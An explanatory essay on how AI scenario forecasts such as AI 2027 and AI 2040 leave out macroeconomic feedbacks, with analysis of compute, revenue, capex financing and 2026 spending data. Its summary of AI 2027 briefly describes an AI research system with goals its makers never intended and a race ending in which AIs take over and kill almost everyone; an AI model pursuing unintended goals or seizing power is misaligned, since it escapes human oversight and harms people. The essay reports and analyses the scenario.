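# AI Scenario Forecasts and the Economy They Leave Out

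## What a scenario forecast is and what it means to leave the economy out

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step account of one possible future, offered as plausible and often backed by quantitative models. Armed forces write such accounts of possible wars, and since the early 2020s a few researchers have written them about artificial intelligence. The AI scenarios tend to describe the leading companies, their chips and the governments around them in close detail, and the rest of the economy only briefly. Critics object that the economy would change as AI advances. Data centres need funding, automation takes away wages that people would have spent, and inputs such as electricity become more expensive as AI companies buy more of them. Such an effect is a macroeconomic feedback if it in turn changes how fast AI advances or how widely people use it.

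### AI 2027 and what kind of claim it makes

The best-known example is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains AI systems to do AI research. Its agents are clumsy in mid-2025, but by early 2026 its systems make its work on algorithms 50% faster. In February 2027 China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model (the learned numbers that define it). A month later OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, and by September it has a system that does AI research better than any human and has goals its makers never intended. Warning signs leak to the press, and a committee of people from the company and the government votes on whether to keep using the system. In the "race" ending they keep using it, superintelligence arrives by December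 2027, robot factories spread during 2028, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending the company spends a few months moving to a safer design, and humans keep control.

A probability forecast, such as a 70 percent chance of rain, spreads belief over many outcomes, whereas a scenario describes just one, such as a storm that arrives on Tuesday at three. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the story as roughly their mode, the single most likely course. Their medians, the dates with even odds of an earlier or later arrival, were later. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text for general readers, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that people treat it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. For the stretch of 2027 in which AI overtakes people, the team thought a pace up to about five times slower or faster was plausible.

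Each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely to happen exactly as written. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explained why this is a problem in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Suppose some drastic event has a 3 percent chance of happening in any given month. The most likely story for each month leaves it out. But the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 percent, so a writer who picks the most likely story for every month ends up with a two-year story that is more likely to be wrong than right. Lifland thought in hindsight that the team had probably included too few surprises. A reviewer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, made the same complaint in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), calling the story "unrealistically smooth" and adding that shocks such as tariffs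 or a war can slow AI down more than lucky breaks can speed it up. A recession or a credit crunch is a shock of this type. Leaving it out biases the scenario's dates early, though it doesn't show that the writers thought it impossible.

A forecast also differs from a recommendation. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that they hoped what they depicted would not happen. Their group, the AI Futures Project, published a 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, that is by its own description "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments act together and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario assumes the government does what the team advises. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* argued that people broadly took the 2027 story as a recommendation too, whatever the intent behind it, and as a warning about competition with China.

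Other groups write several scenarios at once to use in planning. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, so that officials can test a policy against each. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, argues that anyone who tries to write a plausible story in which a proposal works soon finds the proposal's weak points. A writer who had to state who lends the money each year, and at what rate, would find weak points in a scenario's economics too.

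### Terms

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, usually because AI speeds up AI research. A carpenter who keeps using his tools to make better tools gets faster every month, unlike one who only makes chairs. In AI 2027, takeoff lasts about nine months, from the superhuman coder in March to superintelligence in December.

*Effective compute* is computing power multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. Twice the computing power and algorithms one and a half times as efficient give three times the effective compute. The AI Futures Project attributes about half of recent AI progress to each factor. So when OpenBrain's algorithmic research runs ten times as fast but its stock of chips, which someone must keep paying to expand, grows at the normal rate, overall progress runs only about 5.5 times as fast (half of ten plus half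 of one).

Most of that payment is *capex* (capital expenditure), which here means spending on data centres, chips and power. A baker's spending on an oven is capex, while spending on flour is not. Because the oven takes years to earn back its price, interest rates affect the decision to buy it more than the decision to buy flour.

An *exogenous* quantity is set outside a model, and an *endogenous* one is determined inside it. In a model of one farmer deciding what to sow, the rain is exogenous and the size of the harvest is endogenous. The price of wheat is also exogenous, because one farmer's crop is too small to affect it much. In a model of the whole country, the price is endogenous, because it falls if every farmer sows wheat.

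Economists make the same distinction for whole markets. *Partial equilibrium* analysis studies one market and holds the rest of the economy fixed, while *general equilibrium* analysis lets all markets adjust together. Suppose people stop using travel agents. A partial equilibrium analysis includes only the agencies' lost revenue and their staff's lost jobs. A general equilibrium analysis also includes the commission that travellers save and spend on something else, and the jobs that some of the staff find where that money goes. Capital Economics, a research consultancy, criticised a scenario in which AI eliminates intermediaries from insurers to travel agencies, arguing that what disrupts one industry need not harm the economy as a whole.

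### Three channels from the economy back to AI

The economy affects AI progress most directly through funding. AI companies pay for capital spending out of revenue, share sales and loans. Progress slows if investors lose patience, or if so many data-centre builders borrow at once that interest rates rise and fewer projects are worth doing. Progress speeds up if each advance lifts revenue and share prices, because companies then have more income to spend and raise more money from each share they sell.

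The worry that economic limits will slow AI progress rests partly on arithmetic. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (November 2025) points out that exponential growth in inputs becomes exponentially harder to sustain, though it found no sign yet of investment slowing. A LessWrong critique, *Comments on “AI 2027”*, argues that if the current pace of spending on AI research cannot last, it matters a great deal exactly how much more progress a superhuman coder requires. One due in 2027 may arrive before spending slows, but one due in 2031 may not. Alexander's answer, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, is "We predict they get the money", since nobody turns down a chance to invest in a superintelligence. That seems right for the case he was writing about, in which superintelligences already exist and want factories, but the harder question is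 who pays in the years before they exist.

Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, judged that rising share prices had so far supported American spending more than AI capex had, because they made shareholders feel richer. He thought this support was fragile, but saw little evidence that the boom's financing was too. A fall in AI shares would cut household spending and AI companies' funding at the same time.

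Through the labour channel, AI affects wages and what people buy with them. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) noted that one person's spending becomes another person's income. It discussed a scenario published in February 2026 by Citrini Research, a firm that writes for investors, and Alap Shah. In the scenario, AI improves, companies lay off office workers, the workers spend less, and firms whose profits are under pressure buy still more AI, which leads to more layoffs. The national accounts still show growth from what Citrini called "ghost GDP", which Fortune (2026) explained as output that never circulates through the real economy because machines don't buy things for pleasure.

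Citrini calls this a negative feedback loop, though engineers would call it positive because each round reinforces the last. It has opposing effects on the pace of AI. Poorer households buy less of everything, including whatever AI companies and their customers sell, which slows progress, but firms under financial pressure put more money into AI, which speeds it up. If laid-off workers accept lower wages, human labour also becomes cheaper relative to software, and employers have less reason to automate.

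The saved wages do not disappear either. Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* reports the economist Guy Berger's argument that they become profits, lower prices, investment or tax revenue. The newsletter's writer adds that some of the money goes into AI infrastructure. A reply on LessWrong, *Citrini's scenario is a great but deeply flawed thought*, also criticizes Citrini for leaving out the gains in real wealth. So a scenario built around the economy can omit feedbacks too, and Citrini's omission makes the outcome look worse. But the critics have not shown that the recycled money would support broad household demand. If most of it went into data centres, AI would advance faster while household spending stayed weak.

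Prices are the remaining channel. When AI companies want more electricity, transformers or electricians than the market can quickly supply, prices rise and each dollar of capex buys less. If the cost of building and running a data centre doubled, the same budget would pay for half as much compute. High prices also attract new supply, reward engineers who find ways to use fewer chips, and give AI companies a reason to use their own systems to ease the shortage. These responses speed up progress, usually after a delay. Time may also be a scarce input. Windows on Theory notes that if AI systems come to learn from scientific experiments or from acting in the world, waiting for results could slow them down, though it reports seeing no such slowdown in 2025.

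AI 2027 contains a small example of a price that stays fixed. In early 2027, OpenBrain pays people to record themselves solving long tasks. A footnote puts the cost at $4 billion a year, based on 20,000 full-time workers earning $100 an hour for 2,000 hours. If rival companies wanted the same people and the going rate rose to $250, the cost would be $10 billion. OpenBrain could afford that, but a similar increase in the prices of chips and power, where it spends far more, would be much harder to afford.

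### Three ways to leave the economy out

The simplest way to leave the economy out is not to mention it. Lifland's spoken summary of AI 2027 covers 2025 to 2030 without mentioning who lends the money or what happens to interest rates. A summary can omit these topics, but when a full scenario omits them, readers cannot tell whether the writers judged the effects small or never considered them.

A writer can also fix the economy by assumption. Lifland said the team finished most of the compute forecast early and "basically just ported" it into the story, and that adjusting the numbers a bit afterwards would not change much. Compute is thus exogenous, meaning that events in the story do not affect it. The LessWrong critique describes the same treatment in the group's timelines model, where after 2028 compute grows 2.35-fold a year and algorithms improve 1.5-fold, about 3.5-fold together, regardless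 of lending, wages or power prices. One advantage of this approach is that a trend line reflects some economics, because the investors who produced the trend were responding to actual interest rates and prices. Another is that a stated growth rate is easy to replace with a different one. But the trend becomes a less reliable guide when conditions leave the range in which it arose, as they would in a takeoff almost by definition.

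Readers most easily overlook the omission of the economy's influence on AI when a scenario does show AI changing the economy. In the AI Futures Project's account of the race ending, 2028 brings "stratospheric" growth, lost jobs and trillions of dollars from Wall Street. That money builds robot factories, so the economy does add to the AIs' physical power. But superintelligence arrived in December 2027, so the 2028 economy cannot hasten or delay it. Alexander describes its arrival as a data centre full of superintelligences "in a world which is otherwise unchanged."

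The order of events is deliberate. One defence of it is that economic feedback takes time, and nine months is too short to build many factories or retrain a workforce. But a bond market can reprice a company's debt in an afternoon. A forecast could avoid all three omissions by making the economy endogenous, as in integrated assessment models, which join a technical process and an economy so that each affects the other.

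### Why size matters

How much it matters that a forecast leaves out the economy depends first on the size of the AI sector. Suppose an economy produces $100 of goods and services this year and $102 next year, with no idle workers or machines and no borrowing from abroad. If the AI sector doubles its spending from 50 cents, or 0.5 percent of GDP, to $1, the amount left for everyone else still rises from $99.50 to $101. Because the rest of the economy doesn't have to give anything up, an analyst can study the AI sector alone, taking wages and interest rates as given.

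Now suppose the sector's spending doubles from $10 to $20. What is left for everyone else falls from $90 to $82, a cut of 9 percent in one year, which is worse than most recessions. Something has to force this cut, such as interest rates high enough that families put off buying houses, electricity prices high enough that factories close, or taxes. The higher rates and prices also make each data centre more expensive for the AI companies. Partial equilibrium fails here because the sector's growth changes the conditions it grows in.

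Other spending would not have to fall as far if the economy had idle capacity, could borrow from abroad, or became more productive because of AI. For other spending to stay at $90 while AI spending rises to $20, output would have to grow from $100 to $110, or 10 percent in a year. A forecaster who has AI spending double from a tenth of GDP should therefore explain whose spending falls, where the extra resources come from, or why growth is already several times its usual rate.

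Kokotajlo and Lifland have data-centre spending grow in 2025 at a rate that would double it every year. If a sector starts at 0.5 percent of GDP and keeps growing at that rate while the rest of the economy stands still, it reaches about 7 percent of GDP after four years and about 14 percent after five. Holding the economy fixed can therefore be safe at the start of a scenario but not by its end.

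## What AI 2027 and its successors say about money and jobs

*AI 2027* contains more economics than its critics suggest. It gives a revenue figure and a compute bill for OpenBrain, its fictional leading company, and discusses jobs and share prices several times. The AI Futures Project also published a separate forecast of chips, costs and sales for each year to 2027. Most of this material describes how AI affects the economy, with much less on how the economy affects AI.

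### Money and jobs in the story

These are the main economic events of the scenario, with the last two rows taken from the race ending.

| Date in the story | Economic events |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | The best AI agents cost hundreds of dollars a month. They are unreliable, but many companies find uses for them. |
| Late 2026 | OpenBrain has annual revenue of $35 billion and compute costs of $40 billion. The stock market is up 30 percent for the year. AI has taken some jobs and created others, and junior software engineers struggle to find work. |
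| July 2027 | OpenBrain starts selling a model that outperforms its own typical employee. Investors put billions into start-ups built on such models, and companies almost stop hiring new programmers. |
| August 2027 | The White House offers job training and unemployment insurance, and points to a historic stock market boom. |
| December 2027 | GDP is "ballooning". |
| 2028 | Growth is "stratospheric" and tax revenue keeps pace. Displaced workers take highly paid jobs building factories, which by the end of the year make a million robots a month. |

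AI 2027 gives fewer numbers after 2026, when it expects AI to start having a large effect on its own development. It explains that its forecasts up to then mostly extend straight lines for compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. Its account of money is therefore most precise for the years before that effect becomes large.

The order of events also delays the effect on jobs. OpenBrain has Agent-2 in January 2027 and its superhuman coder, Agent-3, in March, but it uses both only for its own research. In May the president's advisers wonder whether an economic crisis is coming, and the delay in releasing the models gives them some time. The first product that could replace office workers on a large scale goes on sale in July, five months before superintelligence. This delay is a better reason to set lost wages aside than a short takeoff alone, since even a fast feedback needs something to start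 it. But the reason holds only if OpenBrain can do without the income. A company that needed sales to pay for its next data centre would have to release its models sooner, and the layoffs would begin sooner too.

In AI 2027, the White House draws up a plan in August 2027 to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to take data centres from OpenBrain's American rivals and give them to OpenBrain. Without any purchase, that would raise the company's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent, the largest jump in compute that anyone in the story contemplates.

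### The compute forecast starts from factories

Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, begins its supplement on computing power, *Compute Forecast* (2025), with how many chips the world can make. He expects a given area of chip to become 1.35 times as powerful each year and the area produced to grow 1.65-fold, so the world's stock of AI compute grows about 2.25-fold a year. He expects the stock to rise from the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100 chips in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The tightest limits on production are high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that connects memory to processors.

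Dean next projects that the leading company's share of this compute will rise from about 5 percent to between 15 and 20 percent, so its own supply will grow 3.4-fold a year. He then works out the spending this requires. Computation gets about 1.4 times cheaper each year, so the company's spending must grow about 2.4-fold a year (3.4 divided by 1.4). A lender would instead start with how much money the company could raise, then calculate how many chips it could buy.

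| Dean's forecast, in billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company's revenue | 1 | 4 | 14 | 45 | 140 |
| Leading company's compute cost | 1.8 | 6 | 16 | 40 | 100 |
| Worldwide spending on AI data centres | 110 | 270 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

In this table, OpenBrain's revenue overtakes its compute cost in 2026, at $45 billion against $40 billion. In the scenario itself, 2026 revenue is $35 billion, which leaves the company $5 billion short. The difference determines whether OpenBrain enters takeoff covering its compute cost from sales or still depending on investors, even before counting salaries. Another table in the supplement puts compute spending at $30 billion in 2026 and $120 billion in 2027. Such mismatches can persist because nothing later in the calculation depends on these figures. If revenue had determined how many chips OpenBrain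 could buy, AI 2027 would have needed a single figure.

The scenario's box for 2026 also lists "global AI capex" of $1 trillion. The small print describes this as the cost of owning all the compute in use, which is the value of equipment bought over several years. It isn't comparable to Dean's $600 billion, which is what companies spend in one year.

Spending in Dean's table grows by about half in 2025 and again in 2026, then by two thirds in 2027, slower than the annual doubling discussed earlier. A trillion dollars in 2027 would be a little under 1 percent of world output, but Dean places about 50 of the world's 60 gigawatts of AI power demand in the United States. If spending were distributed in the same way, the American share would be nearly 3 percent of the country's GDP, large enough to make it questionable to assume that interest rates and electricity prices stay fixed.

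To project revenue, Dean extended OpenAI's recent growth and drew on FutureSearch, a forecasting company that expected OpenBrain to reach $100 billion in mid-2027. FutureSearch had found that the fastest-growing companies were taking less and less time to go from $1 billion to $100 billion in revenue. Growing that much in four years would set a record but fit the trend. FutureSearch also estimated what customers would pay for different kinds of agent.

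Dean's revenue forecast is hard to reconcile with OpenBrain keeping its best models to itself. The share of OpenBrain's compute that serves customers falls from 28 percent in 2026 to 13 percent at the end of 2027. Because OpenBrain's total compute is growing, the amount serving customers still rises by about 60 percent from one year to the next, but revenue more than triples. Revenue per chip serving customers would have to nearly double. Models that are cheaper to run could make that possible, though the one OpenBrain releases in July 2027 would have only half a year to affect revenue.

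Dean allows the economy some influence over who gets compute. Meta's share of the world's supply falls from 12 to 9 percent because revenue from its mostly open models doesn't justify building as fast as its rivals. The leading company starts building its own data centres partly because its revenue is running at $50 billion a year by the end of 2026. Dean chose the numbers and gives these reasons for them, but no formula connects a company's revenue to its chips.

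Dean's forecast also includes one price that responds to AI progress, the price of chips. As AI companies compete harder for chips in 2027, the price rises, and a dollar buys only 1.2 times as much computation as it did the year before, instead of about 1.5 times. A fixed budget would then buy a fifth less new compute than it otherwise would, but in the forecast the company buys the same number of chips and pays more for them.

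### Inputs that the models hold fixed

AI 2027 bases its dates on two models. The timelines model estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive by extending the trend in the length of coding tasks AI can handle, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It then adjusts for the difference between METR's tasks and real work. The takeoff model estimates how long each later step takes, such as the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher. For each one, AI 2027 estimates how long humans alone would need to make the software improvements, then shortens that time according to how much AI speeds up the work.

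This speed-up is endogenous, because better AI does faster research, which produces better AI. Compute is exogenous, so when OpenBrain runs short of it in mid-2027, the company moves chips from other uses to research instead of bidding for more. Dean forecasts that the share of compute used for experiments will rise from 6 percent in 2026 to 35 percent in late 2027. According to the project's summaries, neither model uses revenue, wages or share prices.

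In December 2025 the group replaced these with the AI Futures Model. Its first milestone is the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. The model estimates how much effective compute an automated coder requires and simulates when the leading company will have it. According to the AI Futures Project's update of August 2026, how fast effective compute grows depends on trends in computing power and human research labour, and on the automation of research by AI. The authors supply the two trends, and the model calculates the automation.

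One of them, Brendan Halstead, said in the update that the trend data was from December and that he now expected more AI capex. Someone has to notice such a change and enter it into this model, whereas in an integrated assessment model, higher expected revenue could raise investment and compute automatically.

When the forecasters adjust the model's results by hand, they allow for some economic effects that it leaves out. Eli Lifland shortened his takeoff forecast, mainly to allow for AI automating chip research, chip production and the wider economy. For a similar reason, Halstead made very long takeoffs less likely by capping the takeoff in each simulation at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. The forecasters also adjusted in the other direction for shortages of training data and unknown bottlenecks. None of them listed expensive credit or a fall in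 investment.

Part of the explanation may be a condition that the group made explicit in August. Its dates now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. The group gives the example of governments not intervening, but doesn't say whether the condition also excludes a funding collapse. If it does, a credit crunch that delayed the automated coder by three years wouldn't show the forecast to be wrong. Anyone who wants to know when the automated coder will actually arrive has to account for the risk of a funding shortage separately.

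### Revenue as a sign of capability

The August update did bring an economic quantity into the model. The authors had become dissatisfied with METR's measure because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to an automated coder. They added two other ways to locate that milestone, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on the leading AI developer's revenue.

The revenue method begins by measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The leading score was 161 at the time and was rising by about 15 points a year. In the model, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points.

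The authors then fit a curve from the index to revenue. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points. They guess how much the leading company would be earning when it had just achieved an automated coder, and use the curve to find the score at which revenue reaches that level. In symbols, if revenue is R now and R* at the milestone, and k is the number of points that go with a tenfold rise in revenue, then

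required score = 161 + k × log₁₀(R*/R).

The model converts this score into effective compute, and its simulation of research and computing power gives the date.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the leading company earns $50 billion a year and that the authors expect $500 billion at the milestone. With k at 15, the required score is 176, about a year away at the current rate. But the authors expect revenue growth to slow, and use a median of fivefold to sevenfold growth a year instead of the tenfold growth that Anthropic had managed for several years. At sixfold growth, k is about 19 and the wait is about 15 months. If the right figure for the milestone were $5 trillion, the wait would double to about two and a half years. Fast growth limits the effect of this tenfold error, which would move the date by more than three years if revenue only doubled each year.

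The forecasting model therefore treats revenue as a sign of capability, not as a limit on spending. If a price war halved the leading company's revenue while its AI models stayed as good as before, the required score in the example with sixfold growth would rise by about six points, and the automated coder would arrive nearly five months later. The company would still get the same chips at the same pace. The delay comes from a higher estimate of how capable AI must be to reach the milestone, when the more likely problem is that the company can't afford its next data centre.

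All three methods gave similar dates, which Daniel Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. The agreement is some evidence that the milestone is placed sensibly. But the methods differ only in where they place it, and they all make the same assumptions about how computing power will grow. A funding shortage that slowed data-centre construction would delay all three dates, so their agreement isn't evidence that funding will be sufficient.

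The authors acknowledge that a company's revenue also depends on its profit margins and the share of compute it devotes to customers, and that the relationship between revenue and capability may not stay exponential. They give the most weight to the programmer speed-up, partly because the speed-up that would correspond to an automated coder is clearer than the revenue that would.

Readers who commented on the AI Futures Project's update distrusted the revenue method for other reasons. One pointed out that competition among several companies with equally good models can hold revenue down however capable the models become, which would make the method's dates too late. Another objected that much AI revenue in 2026 came from trial projects at large companies and from computing deals that suppliers had financed, so revenue could keep rising even if capability did not improve. In that case the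 dates would be too early.

The objection about competition seems stronger than the one about supplier financing. The method counts only the AI developer's revenue, so when a chip maker invests in an AI company that then buys its chips, the money inflates the chip maker's sales but not the revenue being counted. Supplier financing could still distort the result indirectly if it let AI companies sell below cost and so sell more. Competition affects the measured revenue directly, and an AI company can't choose to avoid it.

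### How the forecasts compare with events

In August 2026 the group judged that AI progress was running at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75 percent of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo added that at 60 percent it would arrive in early 2028.

Spending has grown faster than in the scenario. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows capital spending by the largest cloud and data-centre companies rising from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025. Its figure of $777 billion for 2026 must include an estimate for the rest of the year. Dean put spending on AI data centres at $270 billion, $400 billion and $600 billion for the same three years. Large cloud companies also build things unrelated to AI, and other companies build AI data centres, so the two series don't measure quite the same thing and their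 growth rates are easier to compare. Dean expected about 50 percent growth in each of the two years, while Vanguard's figures grew by 73 and then 87 percent.

OpenAI's compute spending was close to Dean's forecast for the leading company in 2025 and was expected to exceed it in 2026. Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, reports testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That implies about $17 billion for 2025, compared with Dean's forecast of $16 billion. The 2026 figure is a quarter above his forecast of $40 billion. OpenAI also expects its data-centre capacity to reach the low double-digit gigawatts in 2027, close to the 10 gigawatts that Dean forecast for the leading company.

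The revenue forecast drew more specific criticism than any other economic forecast. *Comments on "AI 2027"* called the forecast of $140 billion in 2027 implausible, because OpenAI did not expect to pass $125 billion until 2029. It also found that FutureSearch had put OpenAI's paying subscribers in April 2025 at 27 million, when the actual number was 20 million, and had apparently assumed that one company would almost monopolise the market for agents.

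The point about monopoly has held up better than the doubts about growth. Dean's forecast has the leading company's revenue slightly more than triple each year from 2025 to 2027, while Anthropic's had been growing tenfold a year. Annualised revenue scales up a recent month or quarter to a full year, so this doesn't establish what any company will earn in all of 2026. Anthropic's growth does suggest that OpenAI's subscriptions and plans were a poor basis for predicting how much customers would spend on AI. But that growth went to a rival of OpenAI, which a forecast built around one dominant seller would have missed.

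AI has sped up coding less than AI 2027 forecast. In the scenario, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic research 50 percent faster in early 2026 and three times as fast in January 2027. Kokotajlo's median estimate in August 2026 was that AI doubled the speed of programmers at AI companies. The evidence available to him varied widely. METR had measured a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which it thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff had reported an average speed-up of 4 times in an internal survey that April, though employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, privately estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times for AI research labour as a whole.

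Even if programmers work twice as fast, algorithmic research speeds up by less, because experiments still take time to run and someone has to choose them. The authors grade this speed-up as much further behind schedule than their other measures. They say this is partly because they have since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of the scenario.

So AI progress fell behind the scenario while spending on data centres exceeded it, which makes a shortage of money an unlikely cause of the delay up to August 2026. Higher prices could still have contributed, since they reduce the number of chips that the same spending buys. A shortage of money is harder to rule out after 2027. The forecasts that the investment company collected show capital spending reaching about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Dean expected growth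 in chip production to slow after 2027 from 1.65-fold a year to about 1.25-fold as chip factories reach capacity. On these forecasts, if the automated coder arrives in 2030 instead of 2027, the additional years of development will not have the rapid spending growth of the years before.

### The economy in AI 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the group published in July 2026, covers the economy much more prominently. Dean led the modelling of compute and economics, according to the Japanese site Timewell. In a footnote that a reader quoted under the AI Futures Project's announcement, world GDP grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, even though governments limit AI progress and robot production. That is about 70 percent a year, or a doubling every 16 months.

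The plan also explains how people live when AI does most of the work. A summary on the investing platform Webull describes a "Citizen's Dividend", through which the American government gives adults most of the money it collects from permits for compute and robots. The payment is $45,000 per adult in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. Adults in other countries, except China, receive an average of $1,200 a year. AI has a "labor share" of 85 percent by 2035, which seems to mean its share of the work. Economists normally use the phrase for the part of national income paid to workers.

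These payments depend heavily on the growth forecast. With about 270 million American adults, the 2032 dividend would cost around $12 trillion, roughly two fifths of current American GDP. The 2035 dividend would cost $270 trillion, more than twice current world output. An economy that grows 70 percent a year becomes about 14 times as large in five years, so the government could perhaps afford this if growth matched the forecast. At a tenth of that growth rate, it would have to cut the dividend drastically.

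Unlike *AI 2027*, the plan includes ways for the economy to affect AI development. Permit fees discourage companies from adding chips or robots by making each additional one more expensive, and the dividend replaces households' lost wages so they can keep buying what the machines produce. But governments set the limits, so the speed of AI progress still doesn't depend on how much lenders will lend or customers will spend.

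Scott Alexander stressed in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that America makes only good choices in the plan. The plan is a recommendation, so governments ignoring it would not be evidence against its economics. But economists can dispute the claim that following the plan would lead to 200-fold growth.

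## Who pays for the computing power

The AI Futures Project's models extend a trend in computing power, but somebody has to pay for each year's growth. With more chips and data centres, a company can train better models and serve more customers, which brings in revenue. That revenue, plus whatever lenders and shareholders add, determines how much computing power the company can buy the following year. Anyone who extends the trend is assuming that this money will keep growing fast enough to sustain it.

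### The budget constraint

In any year, a company's spending on equipment has a ceiling:

capex ≤ operating cash flow + new debt + new equity.

Operating cash flow is what customers pay minus what it costs to run the business, including wages, electricity and interest. New debt means borrowing minus repayments, and new equity means money from selling shares minus dividends and share buybacks. A company can also spend its savings, but only until they run out. *Free cash flow* is operating cash flow minus capex. When it is negative, the company has to cover the shortfall from savings or with money from lenders and shareholders.

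How fast could spending grow if outsiders contributed nothing? Suppose $100 of equipment earns $26 a year after running costs and wears out after five years, which is a return of 10 percent. A company that puts all these earnings into new equipment can raise its capex by 10 percent a year and no faster. In general, equipment can fund growth equal to its own rate of return. If each dollar of equipment earns c dollars a year for five years, the growth rate g that it can fund solves

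1 = c × [1/(1 + g) + 1/(1 + g)² + … + 1/(1 + g)⁵],

which is also the equation for the rate of return.

| Growth in capex per year | What $100 of equipment must earn each year to fund it alone | Share of capex covered if $100 of equipment earns $26 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $26 | 100% |
| 20% | $33 | 79% |
| 50% | $58 | 46% |
| 100% | $103 | 26% |

Capital spending by the largest cloud companies was growing 87 percent in 2026, according to Vanguard's figures. If that pace continued, equipment earning a 10 percent return would cover less than a third of the spending. The cloud companies can pay part of the rest from older businesses such as advertising and online shopping. OpenAI has no older business, so it depends more on investors.

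### What $725 billion has to earn

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capex for 2026, by a count that the Financial Times made after their first-quarter results. Suppose everything they bought lasted five years and investors required a return of 10 percent. After running costs, the purchases would have to earn

725 × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10⁻⁵) ≈ 191,

or $191 billion a year for five years. Customers would have to pay more than that. If running costs took 40 cents of every dollar of sales, the sales would have to reach about $319 billion a year.

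The result depends more on how long the equipment lasts than on the return investors require. Raising the required return from 10 to 15 percent increases the result from $191 billion to $216 billion. Keeping the return at 10 percent but shortening the equipment's life from five years to three increases it to $292 billion.

This capex also covers spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and the new servers all four companies would need anyway for their ordinary cloud services. If three quarters of the money went to AI, the AI equipment would have to earn about $143 billion. Some of that could come from better-targeted advertisements or lower costs inside the companies, which nobody would count as AI revenue. Buildings and power connections last much longer than chips, so a single five-year life is a rough average.

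The sums become harder to imagine if spending doubles every year. The table assumes American GDP of about $32 trillion in 2026, growing 5 percent a year before adjusting for inflation.

| Year | Capex of the four companies | Share of US GDP | Needed each year from that year's purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $725 billion | 2.3% | $191 billion |
| 2027 | $1.45 trillion | 4.3% | $383 billion |
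| 2028 | $2.9 trillion | 8.2% | $765 billion |
| 2029 | $5.8 trillion | 15.7% | $1.53 trillion |

In 2030, all four years' purchases would be in use, and they would have to earn $2.9 trillion after running costs, about 7 percent of GDP. Americans would not pay all of this, because the companies also build and sell abroad. But a forecaster who expects doubling to last until 2029 would also have to expect AI to be producing a noticeable share of national income by then.

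Banks expect much less. J.P. Morgan expected worldwide capital spending on AI to total $5.5 trillion by 2030, including $900 billion in 2026, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout in October as AI spending fears deepen* (2026). That leaves an average of $1.15 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, close to the plateau in the forecasts that Vanguard collected. The four companies in the table would pass J.P. Morgan's total early in 2029.

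### How the companies paid in 2026

Spending plans rose during the year. By the end of October, five technology companies were set to spend as much as $828 billion in 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026). This total is higher than the $725 billion figure partly because it includes one more company, but Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had also raised their forecasts.

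According to Croucher's *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (2026), the European Central Bank (ECB) found that free cash flow turned negative in 2026 for most American hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. Their capital spending had outgrown their operating cash flow, so they had to cover the difference with debt and equity.

Hyperscalers had issued $279 billion of bonds in 2026 by early December, more than two and a half times their 2025 total, according to Reuters' *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*. That is roughly a third of what the five companies planned to spend, though Reuters' hyperscalers may not be exactly the same five. Borrowing by specialised data-centre companies, chipmakers and individual building projects brought AI-related debt for the year above $500 billion.

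These totals leave out commitments that don't yet count as debt, such as a lease on an unfinished data centre. The ECB puts the technology companies' off-balance-sheet AI commitments at more than $4 trillion (Lichtenberg 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). That is considerably more than the debt on their balance sheets, according to the Swedish news report *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* (Realtid). A large commitment makes a company more vulnerable if revenue disappoints, and slower to cut spending because it has already signed the contracts.

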